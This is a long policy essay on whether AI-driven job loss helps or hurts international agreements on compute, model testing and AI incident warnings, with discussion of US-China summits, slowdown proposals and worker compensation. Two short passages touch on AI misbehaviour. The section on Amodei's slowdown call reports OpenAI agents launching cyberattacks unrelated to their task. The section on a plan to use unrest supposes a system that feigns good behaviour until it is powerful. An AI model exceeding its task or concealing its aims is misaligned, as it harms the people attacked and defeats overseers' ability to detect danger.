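Job loss could do the most damage to agreements on compute, because governments already treat chips and data centres as a source of jobs as well as power. Agreements on testing AI models are less at risk because few voters have heard of them, though a government could turn a national test into a trade barrier. Arrangements for warning other countries about AI accidents are probably the safest. The United States and China agreed to set one up in September 2026, while they were still bargaining over tariffs. Most obstacles to AI agreements so far have come from national security concerns, and no agreement has clearly failed because of job loss.

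### AI nationalism began before AI took jobs

In 1937 the economist Joan Robinson wrote about "beggar-thy-neighbour" policies, which benefit one country at the expense of others. She had in mind governments that manipulated tariffs and exchange rates during the Great Depression to keep their own people in work. In *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, Aaronson (2025) asks whether governments now treat AI the same way. Some exclude foreign firms from subsidy schemes for high-speed computing, require local content in AI products or restrict exports of advanced chips. Aaronson calls such nation-centred policies AI nationalism, and describes American limits on China's access to chips, data and capital as an extreme example.

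Aaronson suggests several reasons why officials act this way. Business leaders may press them to limit foreign competitors, or they may want a way to pressure another government into changing its behaviour. They may trust only domestic suppliers to keep data safe. They may also want to hold back a rival's AI to protect national security. Protecting workers from AI is not among these reasons, although Aaronson notes that governments want to limit job losses from AI.

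The timing also suggests that job loss did not originally cause AI nationalism. AI nationalism took hold in the United States after China made AI a national priority in 2015, and then spread to American allies. ChatGPT was not released until 2022. Job loss from AI could still strengthen AI nationalism, though economic nationalists who care mainly about workers might want to slow down their own country's models.

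### How to tell a security rule from a jobs rule

A government's stated reason for a rule is a poor guide to its purpose. Governments have a reason to cite security because trade agreements let members break the usual rules to protect national security, but a threat to jobs normally justifies only temporary limits on imports. The United States called its 2018 steel tariff a security measure, although Donald Trump promoted it as a way to bring back steel jobs. A World Trade Organization panel rejected the security argument in 2022.

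Whether a trade restriction limits imports or exports is a clue to whether it is meant to protect jobs. Tariffs protect domestic producers from foreign competition, while export controls reduce their sales abroad. A US government that cared only about jobs would want Nvidia, which designs most of the world's advanced AI chips, to sell as many as it could to China.

| Measure | Usual reason | Likely effect of AI job loss |
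|---|---|---|
| Limits on chip exports | Security | Unclear: chipmakers could argue that the limits cost jobs |
| Tariffs on imported chips | Security and jobs | Pressure to raise them |
| Subsidies for chip factories and data centres | Security and jobs | Pressure to raise them |
| Preferences for national suppliers | Control over data, help for domestic firms | Pressure to extend them |
| Limits on Chinese models | Security | An additional argument for them |

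The effects in the last column are predictions based on who gains and loses under each measure. Nobody has yet tested them on AI.

### Compute: controls without an agreement

No international agreement limits how much compute states may use for AI, or requires them to report it. States instead have national export controls, and the Netherlands and Japan have aligned some of theirs with American ones. The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes how the American controls have expanded unevenly since October 2022. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to American chips. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

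On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department repealed most of the Diffusion Rule and added new controls. One closes a gap that had let Chinese companies rent computing power abroad instead of buying chips. Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go to any data centre, in any country, that provides "significant" compute to Chinese companies. Commerce also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there would pass them on.

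The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so it scores about 990 × 16 = 15,840. About 760 H200s would therefore reach the threshold, while the largest AI data centres have more than 100,000 chips.

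Security explains the rule's main features. The department wanted to stop chips from reaching China, and lawyers expected Congress to examine its record closely. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had also resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy.

One exemption looks more like economic nationalism. In the five newly restricted countries, the licence requirement does not apply to qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States. A Singaporean cloud company may therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor in the same city can import without one, as long as the exporter reports the sale. The exemption makes sense for security if Washington can supervise American companies more easily. But it also gives them an advantage over local rivals, and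 the rule's text doesn't show whether security or that advantage mattered more.

### What a stronger compute agreement would face

Under a stronger agreement, states would report their largest data centres to one another and perhaps accept a common limit on the compute used to train a model. Chipmakers and cloud companies would lose sales, and armed forces would object to revealing theirs. Many construction workers would also oppose a limit, because the data-centre boom gives them work. A government already facing layoffs among office workers would find it hard to give up construction jobs too.

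But people who live near data centres might welcome a limit, as the local ballot measures of 2026 suggest. Job loss could therefore push a government towards or away from a limit on compute, depending on whether laid-off clerks, electricians or residents who oppose data centres have more influence.

Subsidies are a clearer case of beggar-thy-neighbour policy. Suppose the governments of Northland and Southland compete for a company's planned chip factory, which would employ 3,000 people. They bid up to €2 billion, and the company chooses Northland. If the company would have built the factory in one of the two countries anyway, the bidding created no jobs and only moved them, at a cost to Northland's taxpayers. Both governments would gain from an agreement not to bid, but with unemployment rising, neither would want to explain to voters why it had let a factory go.

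The American CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 shows how governments combine support for jobs at home with competition against rival countries. It provided $39 billion to build and modernise chip factories. Companies that applied had to explain how they would train and recruit workers, and those that received money had to limit their expansion in China for ten years.

Poorer countries can't compete on AI investment. Aaronson contrasts a £100 million British investment in AI research, announced in early 2024, with a Saudi plan to invest $40 billion in AI developers. Most governments could not match either. Aaronson finds that AI nationalist policies seem to help the countries that already have the largest technology companies, and warns that these policies could reduce trust between nations. A country that cannot get chips has less reason to accept rules on how others use them.

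Job losses could also weaken export controls. If chipmakers began to cut staff, they could blame the controls, and a government worried about unemployment might relax them. The Netherlands and Japan would then have less reason to restrict their own companies. China's policy could also weaken the controls. Trump's treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said after the November summit that China was ordering few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. That makes it harder to argue that the controls protect security at a reasonable cost.

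### Chinese models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have made China a leading source of these models. In early 2025 Australia and Taiwan barred DeepSeek from government use because of concerns about data security.

In January 2025 Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, proposed banning imports of Chinese AI technology. That November he and Mark Warner, a Democrat, proposed requiring companies to report layoffs caused by AI. The bills were separate, and Hawley argued for the import ban by describing China as a threat. Still, the two bills show that the same politician can campaign on both subjects and could easily combine them.

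A ban on Chinese models would not bring back the jobs they had replaced, because employers would probably switch to American models. Companies that rely on cheap models would oppose a ban, as would many researchers.

Such a ban could also weaken agreements on safety. Access to a large market gives a developer a reason to submit its models for testing. A Chinese company that could not sell in the United States would have less to gain from taking part in American tests, and people everywhere else could still download its models.

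### Evaluation standards: a network with a new name

The main body for cooperation on testing began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, but not China. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

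The members compare methods and run joint tests, but they cooperate informally and do not license models or accept one another's results as legally binding.

The new name fits a wider change. In 2025 the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In announcing the American change, the Commerce Department also told the centre to guard against foreign governments' "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. The centre later tested DeepSeek's models and reported that they were less secure than American ones. Economic nationalism thus added the defence of American companies to the institute's testing work, though this change had no obvious connection with layoffs.

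The US has also begun talks on testing with China. On 10 November 2026 Bessent said that the two governments expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be less cooperation than in the network, whose members test together, because governments can exchange good practice just by describing their methods.

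### How a test becomes a trade barrier

Mutual recognition would go much further. If Japan and the EU recognised each other's tests, a model that passed in Tokyo could go on sale in Paris without another test. Both sides would have to agree on what to test, inspect each other's laboratories and protect companies' secrets. Regulators might object to losing control, and security agencies might refuse to let foreign testers examine sensitive abilities, such as help with cyberattacks.

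Mutual recognition of test results would matter most to small developers. Suppose five countries each require a test that costs $2 million. A developer that sells in all five pays $10 million, or only $2 million if the countries recognise one another's results. A giant company could easily afford the extra $8 million, but without recognition a start-up with $20 million would have to spend half of it on tests.

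European privacy law suggests how slow recognition can be. The EU lets personal data flow freely to countries whose protection it judges adequate. Each decision requires a proposal from the European Commission, an opinion from the data protection board and approval from member states. Aaronson reports that only 15 countries had qualified by 2024. India chose the opposite default in 2023, allowing transfers to any country the government has not restricted.

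A rule can also become a barrier unintentionally. China restricted exports of "important" data in 2023 without clearly defining the term, and European officials complained that the confusion could drive companies away. Vague safety standards could have the same effect, because a foreign developer cannot prepare for a test without knowing what counts as passing.

Job loss could lead governments to create such barriers deliberately. For example, a French government facing mass layoffs could require every model sold to banks to pass a test of its effect on employment. If French banks mainly used American models, American officials would probably call this protectionism. Aaronson notes that the US trade representative had already warned that AI regulation could distort trade.

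Retaliation might then include limits on chip exports. In August 2025 Trump threatened such limits, along with tariffs, against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. France could lose access to chips because of a test it designed to protect jobs, and French and American testers would find it harder to work together. This sequence is possible but has not happened.

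World Trade Organization (WTO) rules offer limited protection. Under the WTO's agreement on technical barriers to trade, product rules should not restrict trade more than a legitimate purpose requires. But that agreement covers goods, and a model that customers use over the internet is probably a service. The WTO's rules on technical standards are weaker for services.

### Safety coordination: the channel for AI incidents

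In September 2026, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington to create a communication channel for AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that also announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The next exchange was due by November. Both governments confirmed the plan in their own statements and said they would also improve communication between their armed forces, according to Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

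EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported on 17 November that public statements did not say who would staff the U.S.-China channel for AI warnings or what would happen after an alert. Bessent had said that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents with its models. Without a common definition of "serious", officials in Beijing and Washington could follow the agreement in good faith and still disagree about whether a warning was due.

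A stronger arrangement would define what counts as an incident, set a deadline for reporting and oblige each side to answer questions. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster, is a useful model because it requires members to report accidents that could affect other countries. AI companies would probably oppose a similar duty, since a report could reveal how their models work or expose them to lawsuits. Military officials might also resist if an incident involved a secret system.

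A communication channel also helps only if both sides use it, and military tension can make them less likely to do so when they most need to talk. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Layoffs are unlikely to damage a channel like this directly, because it costs little and puts nobody out of work. But if layoffs made voters more hostile to China, a president might be embarrassed to keep even a phone line to Beijing.

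### What the leaders agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that they thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" on AI but "didn't get into the definition". The phrase is Trump's description of their conversation.

Other official accounts are narrower or more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for keeping AI under human control. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, reports that Bessent described a specific agreement that humans should always be involved in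 military decisions that use AI.

Even that agreement is unclear. Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions" and later of major military operations. A drone that chose its own target during a small raid would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Both versions go beyond the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi, which covered only nuclear weapons.

| Summit in 2026 | AI | Trade and chips |
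|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | The leaders discussed possible guardrails | Plan for a Board of Trade; Trump said that H200 chips came up |
| Washington, September | Incident channel and regular dialogue | Tariff truce extended by two months; plan to ease tariffs on $30 billion of goods each way |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in military decisions; undefined "minimum guardrails" | No final tariff deal; new American chip controls took effect the same day |

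The two leaders planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December, when they were expected to take up the tariff cuts and the truce.

### The United Nations and rival summits

Countries outside these talks have a separate process at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual dialogue between governments, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. Both are limited to non-military uses, so they don't cover the subject of Trump and Xi's clearest promise.

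The United States has opposed giving the UN a larger role. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to control AI centrally. China has instead proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), a briefing guide for a July dialogue, describes the two countries as moving further apart.

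They nevertheless agreed on the incident channel two months later. Rivalry over who leads global rules does not seem to prevent two governments from making a practical arrangement. But it leaves smaller countries to choose between forums, and a country that has lost jobs to American software might find a Chinese-led forum more attractive.

### Does this show that nationalism blocks cooperation?

Economic nationalists can still agree to cooperate on AI. The American president has made tariffs central to his economic policy and escalated a trade war with China in 2025, yet he agreed to the incident channel in the US–China talks.

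The talks are a much weaker test of whether nationalism blocks agreements that require sacrifices, because neither side promised to train smaller models, delay a release or share chips. On the day the summit's main talks began in September, Trump said that both countries opposed AI guardrails and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Department of Justice, according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reports that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In Shenzhen he again opposed strict rules, while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

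Nationalism seems to have shaped what the governments agreed on without preventing cooperation. They agreed on warnings and human control of weapons, which help both sides without changing who is ahead, but not on chips, where one side's gain could be the other's loss. Bessent made this distinction when he said that the promise on military AI had nothing to do with competition.

The Commerce Department announced new chip controls three days before the summit, and ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) described them as a move against remote use of American technology. China could have used the controls as a reason to cancel the talks, but Xi still met Trump. An export control can evidently coexist with a safety agreement, at least when the agreement requires little of either country and neither leader wants a crisis.

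The AI agreement came during a tariff truce, so it does not show that the two governments could have reached it at the height of the trade war. Calmer trade relations may have made AI talks possible, or a wish for stability may have produced both the truce and the talks. Trade and AI were also linked in practice, since American and Chinese teams discussed AI during their economic and trade consultations in September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), and Bessent has been a leading American voice on both.

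That link could make the channel vulnerable to a new tariff dispute. The truce was due to expire on 10 January 2027. If officials kept using the channel after the truce collapsed, that would be much better evidence that economic nationalism and AI safety can be kept separate.

### Did job loss play any part?

Officials justified the incident channel by citing shared dangers, and Bessent said the dialogue should guard against common risks and prevent misunderstandings. The Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) attributes AI's place at the top of the September agenda to concern about catastrophic risks to humanity. The reasons given for the chip controls were smuggling, remote access and military competition. None of these accounts cites job loss from AI as a reason for an agreement or for its limits.

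Voters' incomes did influence the summits, but on farm trade. In Shenzhen Trump asked Xi to "do more for our farmers". George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that a farm deal could help Trump at home after Republican losses in the midterm elections, particularly in agricultural states. Economic discontent therefore gave a nationalist president a reason to trade more with China. But displaced office workers, unlike farmers, don't sell to China, so they have no comparable reason to want better relations.

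The lack of evidence about job loss is only mildly reassuring, because AI had displaced relatively few people by the time of these talks. Legislators from areas with heavy AI layoffs have not yet had to vote on a demanding AI agreement, so nobody knows whether they would oppose one.

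## Could fear of job loss make AI cooperation easier?

Fear of job loss could make cooperation easier if workers demanded limits that would put a country at too great a disadvantage if it imposed them alone. Polls show that most Americans think AI is developing too fast and want the government to protect workers. There is little sign yet that they are demanding an international agreement, and the main calls in 2026 for a joint slowdown came from people worried about losing control of AI.

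### Why workers might want an international limit

Suppose Northland's animators persuade parliament to limit the use of AI in film studios. Southland's studios are now cheaper, so film companies send their work there. The animators lose their jobs anyway, and Northland's studio owners lose their business. Both groups would gain if Southland adopted the same limit, so the owners, who opposed it in Northland, now have a reason to lobby Southland to adopt it.

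Governments have cooperated to protect workers before. The white phosphorus in cheap matches destroyed the jawbones of people who made them, but safer matches cost more. In 1906 a group of European states agreed in Bern to ban the chemical. The founders of the International Labour Organization wrote in 1919 that a nation's failure to adopt humane working conditions was "an obstacle in the way of other nations" that wanted to improve theirs.

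This reasoning applies only to work that can be done in another country. A city that bans driverless taxis does not lose taxi rides to another country, so its drivers have little reason to care about foreign rules. Programmers, translators and call-centre staff compete with workers abroad, so the demand for joint limits will probably come mainly from them.

### A plan to use unrest

In *Automation and its Discontents*, Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred of the University of Oslo argue for using unrest over automation, rather than AI accidents, to win support for a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne favour using accidents because they think safety work that prevents small ones can backfire by keeping the public too complacent to support a ban on dangerous research.

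Sterri and Skjelbred object that letting accidents happen means accepting serious harm to some people for the sake of a ban that may never come. People also disagree about what an accident means. If an AI system killed a few people, companies could call it a fixable glitch. A much larger accident might come too late for a ban to help. There may be no small accidents, because a dangerous system could behave well until it was powerful enough to stop pretending.

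Mass layoffs are harder to explain away than accidents, and they could mobilise people who are not interested in AI safety, such as union members and small-business owners. Most societies also accept that firms may replace workers with machines, so Sterri and Skjelbred consider allowing automation less objectionable than allowing accidents.

The plan requires job loss to be fast. Workers who lose out gradually may blame themselves for not learning new skills, and governments can calm them with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that supporters of a ban might, in the short run, favour faster automation and oppose measures that soften it, such as labour protections and a universal basic income. Some supporters would speed up automation while others organised the workers it harmed. Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the plan might backfire if the public found out about it.

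So far, AI has mostly reduced hiring, the kind of gradual loss that Sterri and Skjelbred think is least likely to unite workers. They also warn that rapid unemployment could cause an authoritarian backlash and raise geopolitical tension, which would make an international ban harder to reach. They do not show whether worker unity or the backlash would be stronger, and they assume, without giving evidence, that labour movements would coordinate across borders.

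Another objection is that AI could become dangerous before it displaces many workers. Sterri and Skjelbred reply that developers need profitable products to attract investment, so widespread automation will probably come first.

### What Americans want

In a late September 2026 survey of 2,140 American adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to protect workers, and about as many said the same about keeping AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Slightly under half said the same about competing with China.

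If 80% of voters give high priority to protecting workers and about 47% to competing with China, at least 27% give high priority to both. These voters could support a joint slowdown to save jobs or oppose any slowdown that might help China.

Concern for workers does not fully explain who wants AI development to slow down. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans prioritized protecting workers, but 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans.

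The survey did not ask about an agreement with China. A good question would let people choose between slowing down whatever China does, slowing down only if China does too, and not slowing down. Only the second answer would clearly show support for a joint limit. People who think AI is developing too fast could choose any of the three, because they may also fear falling behind.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll published the same month, found that Americans wanted to slow AI's development but not stop it. This preference fits better with an agreement on pace than with the lasting ban that Sterri and Skjelbred want.

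### Unions and the data-centre moratorium

Unions have mostly sought domestic limits on AI, which don't require other countries to act. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for 148 days in 2023 and won contract terms on how American studios may use AI. The Teamsters, whose members include truck drivers, backed California bills that would have required a human in heavy self-driving trucks, but the governor vetoed them.

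Dockworkers have a stronger reason to organise internationally, because ships can avoid a port that refuses to automate. The International Longshoremen's Association went on strike at American ports in October 2024, partly over automation, and met foreign dockworkers' unions in Lisbon in November 2025 to plan joint resistance. This is some evidence for the cross-border movement that Sterri and Skjelbred expect. But clerks whose employer already wants to replace them have much less power than dockworkers, who can stop trade by stopping work.

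Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on building data centres until strong regulations were in place. It would begin and end regardless of what other countries did. If developers built in Canada or the Gulf states instead, the United States would lose construction jobs and American office workers would gain little protection. Some supporters might then want a treaty, like the one Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate with Xi. Opponents could use the same facts to argue that the moratorium helps foreign rivals.

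### The response to Amodei's call for a slowdown

The most prominent call for a slowdown came from the head of an AI company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued in September that companies should improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed three steps:

1. AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
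2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such coordination difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, and take seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

In January, Amodei argued in *The Adolescence of Technology* that if democracies slowed down, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going". He now wants a slowdown, and gives two reasons. AI had become much better at helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks unrelated to their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He lists economic disruption among the risks of AI, but not as one of these two reasons.

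In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to prepare to pace automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a think tank. Although they were asking for a way to slow the automation of their own work, their main stated argument was that automating AI research would pose serious risks, not that it would lead to job loss.

These events are some evidence against Sterri and Skjelbred's view that layoffs are a better trigger than accidents. An accident that did little damage helped persuade the head of a leading company to call for a slowdown, which layoffs had not done. But layoffs were still small, so this was not a fair test of what mass unemployment would do.

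*Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. Anthropic's policy chief, Sarah Heck, asked the government to test advanced models, block unsafe ones and stop sales of the most advanced chips to China. Anthropic was therefore asking for both coordination with China and tighter restrictions on it. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. Voters who distrust technology barons may also distrust a slowdown that the barons request.

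Trump opposed an AI slowdown because he thought China would gain an advantage, and he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) urged the two governments to discuss pacing in their September talks. The summit that month produced no promise to slow down.

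### The danger of slowing down alone

In *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, josefely (2026) writes that many people who know little about AI safety support a slowdown for reasons such as job loss. The post aims to show them how hard a slowdown would be. A country or company that slows down alone may fall behind without making the world much safer. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes a laboratory's proposal for a pause that would begin only if leading laboratories in several countries stopped together.

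A simple game shows how fear of job loss could help or hurt cooperation. Northland and Southland each choose to slow AI development or to race. Northland scores 4 if both slow, 2 if both race, 3 if it races while Southland slows, and 0 if it slows alone. Southland's scores are the same with the roles reversed. The numbers are invented to represent two countries that both prefer a joint slowdown and fear slowing alone.

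If Northland thinks the chance that Southland will slow is p, its expected scores are

slowing = 4 × p + 0 × (1 − p)

racing = 3 × p + 2 × (1 − p)

Slowing and racing have the same expected payoff for Northland when p, the chance that Southland slows, is 2/3. Northland will therefore slow only if it thinks p is at least that high. Both countries could end up racing because each doubts that the other will slow, even though each would prefer that both did.

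Now suppose Northland's voters start to worry about their jobs. If they fear AI itself, Northland's score for racing falls by 1 whatever Southland does, because racing brings layoffs at home. If they fear losing work to Southland's more advanced companies, Northland's score for slowing alone falls by 2.

| What Northland's voters feel | Both slow | Northland slows alone | Northland races alone | Both race | Chance of Southland slowing that Northland needs |
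|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fear for jobs | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 67% |
| Fear of AI at home | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 33% |
| Fear of losing work to Southland | 4 | −2 | 3 | 2 | 80% |
| Both fears | 4 | −2 | 2 | 1 | 60% |
| Fear of losing work to Southland, and hope of taking its work | 4 | −2 | 5 | 2 | No chance is high enough |

Fear of AI makes a joint slowdown easier, but fear of a rival offsets most of that effect, so with both fears Northland needs almost as much confidence in Southland as it did at the start. The second row may understate the confidence needed, because it assumes that slowing alone protects Northland's jobs. If Northland's firms can buy Southland's AI, their workers lose jobs anyway. Lowering the score for slowing alone to −1 would raise the confidence needed from 33% to 50%.

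In the first four rows, Northland would slow if it could be sure that Southland was slowing too. amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that technical tools for checking compliance could let the US and China slow down without trusting each other blindly. In the last row, Northland gains more by racing alone than by joining a slowdown, so in addition to these tools, it would need to face a penalty of more than 1 point for breaking the agreement.

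The game also assumes that the countries are equally advanced. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not accept an agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. If a joint slowdown kept Southland behind, Southland might score the slowdown only 1 and a race 2. It would then refuse to slow down even if it trusted Northland completely.

### A backlash that favours racing

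A backlash over jobs could also lead to strict rules at home and more competition abroad. McGuire expects job losses to cause hardship even if they are temporary, and doubts that arguments about productivity will console people who lose their livelihoods. AI is already unpopular. In a poll McGuire cites, 26% of American voters felt positive about it and 46% felt negative.

McGuire nevertheless thinks that a severe pause would be as politically unsustainable as the present lack of regulation. McGuire instead wants the government to share the gains, extend the American lead over China, test models before release as it does medicines, and limit its own use of AI to monitor citizens. The reason for extending the lead is military. McGuire expects the side with the better model to have a decisive advantage in future wars, and thinks Americans will not accept losing that advantage.

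It is unclear whether voters would reject a slower pace as well as a pause, though the CBS poll suggests that many Americans distinguish the two. But McGuire's programme shows how a government could answer most of the public's complaints without an international agreement. In the game, sharing the gains from AI at home would remove the downside of racing but leave the fear of losing work to Southland. The chance that Northland needs would then rise from 60% to 80%. Sterri and Skjelbred oppose softening the effects of automation for a similar reason, since they expect that contented workers would not demand a ban.

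American nationalists might accept a slowdown that preserved their country's lead, and Amodei argues that a coordinated slowdown could do so. But if Salib is right, China would refuse such a deal because it kept the United States ahead.

### What would change opinion

Public opinion would be most likely to move towards joint limits if AI displaced many people in several countries at about the same time and national limits clearly failed to protect them. But if workers in Northland won a limit and then saw their jobs go to Southland, they could ask for either a treaty or a tariff. A treaty would look achievable if Southland had offered to adopt the same limit, while a tariff would look more reliable if Southland's government were advertising for the contracts Northland had lost.

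Public opinion would be more likely to shift towards rivalry if people lost work to a foreign company or foreign staff. In Di Tella and Rodrik's experiment, job losses from relocation abroad raised support for import restrictions far more than job losses from new technology did. A military crisis with China could also push opinion towards rivalry, and so could a recession if building data centres was one of the few remaining sources of new jobs.

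An AI accident during a wave of layoffs could bring together people who worry about jobs and people who worry about control. At least six in ten Americans give both concerns a high priority, according to the AP-NORC figures. But the two concerns may lead to different agreements. A limit on training the most powerful models could make AI safer without saving clerks' jobs, because employers could keep using the models they already have.

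## Does compensating displaced workers reduce the backlash?

Governments could try to stop a backlash before it reaches foreign policy by compensating workers who lose out to AI, for example with unemployment benefits, wage insurance or retraining. Help for workers hurt by trade seems to have reduced the political backlash somewhat, and welfare cuts seem to have increased it. There is much less evidence that compensation reduces a backlash to automation, partly because most people whose votes are influenced by automation still have their jobs and would receive nothing.

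### Helping workers and changing votes

A policy's effect on workers can differ from its effect on votes. The American tariffs of 2018 won votes for Trump without adding jobs, while a good retraining course may raise participants' pay but change few votes, because their neighbours never hear about it.

In a hypothetical county with 50,000 voters, an insurer lays off 500 clerks. The government compensates all of them, which stops one in ten from switching to a nationalist party. That changes 50 votes, or 0.1%. If the programme also reassures one in a hundred of the other 49,500 voters enough to keep them from switching, it changes another 495 votes, or about 1%. Compensation would therefore affect elections mainly through people who never claim it, which was also the idea behind embedded liberalism after 1945. This only works if those people know the programme exists and expect it to cover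 them.

### Help for workers hurt by trade

The best American evidence comes from Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962 to make tariff cuts easier to accept. A group of workers, or a union or employer on their behalf, petitioned the Labor Department, and an investigator decided whether imports or production moving abroad had contributed to their layoffs. Workers whose petitions succeeded could get retraining, income support while they trained, and money to look for work elsewhere or to move. Those aged 50 or over could choose wage insurance, which paid part of the gap between their old wage and a lower new one.

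The programme's authority to take on new groups of workers lapsed on 1 July 2022, and Congress had not restored it by the end of 2025. The programme would have done little for people displaced by AI anyway, because workers who lost jobs to software in the United States did not qualify.

Yotam Margalit studied county votes in the 2000 and 2004 US presidential elections and found that voters punished the president's party more for jobs lost to foreign competition, especially offshoring, than for other job losses. They punished it less where the government had approved more of the affected workers for assistance. Melinda Ritchie and Hye Young You later found that Donald Trump had less support in counties that had received more of this assistance. Both results are consistent with compensation reducing the backlash, but counties where workers win assistance may differ in other ways. For example,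 a strong union may file more petitions for assistance and also persuade its members to vote Democratic.

Benjamin Hyman found a better way to test whether the programme helped workers. Some investigators approved many more petitions than others, and cases were assigned to them almost at random, so similar groups of workers could get different decisions. Using records on about 300,000 workers, Hyman estimated that approval raised a worker's total earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, mainly through training. But the annual gain shrank to zero by the end of that period.

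*Adjusting to Automation* is more pessimistic about the training, reporting that only 37% of participants found work in the occupation they had trained for. This doesn't contradict Hyman, since someone who trains as an electrician and becomes a building manager may still earn more. In the *Wall Street Journal* article *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition*, former senator Phil Gramm and Michael Solon argue that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions idle. Hyman's estimate is evidence against the claim that they have failed. It is also partial evidence against the claim about idleness, because workers who got assistance were more likely to be employed.

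The help was small, so any effect on votes was probably small too. Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated in 2013 that household incomes in areas exposed to Chinese imports fell by roughly ten times as much as government payments to residents rose. The American experience is therefore a poor test of generous compensation. Economic Security Project's *Shaping Markets* draws on the policy researcher Jacob Leibenluft's study of these failures, and recommends that help for workers displaced by AI match the scale of the disruption, arrive quickly and let workers make their own choices.

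### What happened when Britain cut support

The economist Thiemo Fetzer studied the opposite change, the British government's cuts to welfare benefits from 2010. The cuts cost working-age adults an average of about £440 a year each. The loss was about twice as large in Blackpool, a poor seaside town, because more people there received benefits. Fetzer found that support for the UK Independence Party rose more in the places that lost more. By his estimate, Britain might have voted to remain in the EU without the cuts.

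Poor towns were also losing industry, so comparing places alone could mistake the effects of industrial decline for those of austerity. Fetzer therefore also followed individuals over time. People who lost money through specific reforms, such as a cut in housing benefit for tenants with a spare bedroom, became more likely to support UKIP and to feel that politicians did not care about them. This is stronger evidence than the American county studies, and it agrees with the meta-analysis in which austerity had one of the most consistent effects on populism.

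Adding £440 of support would not necessarily win back the votes that cutting £440 lost, because people tend to resent losing something they had more than they welcome gaining the same amount. The safest lesson is that a government facing AI job losses should avoid cutting benefits to pay for other things, although unemployment would strain its budget at the same time.

### Do generous welfare states have a weaker radical right?

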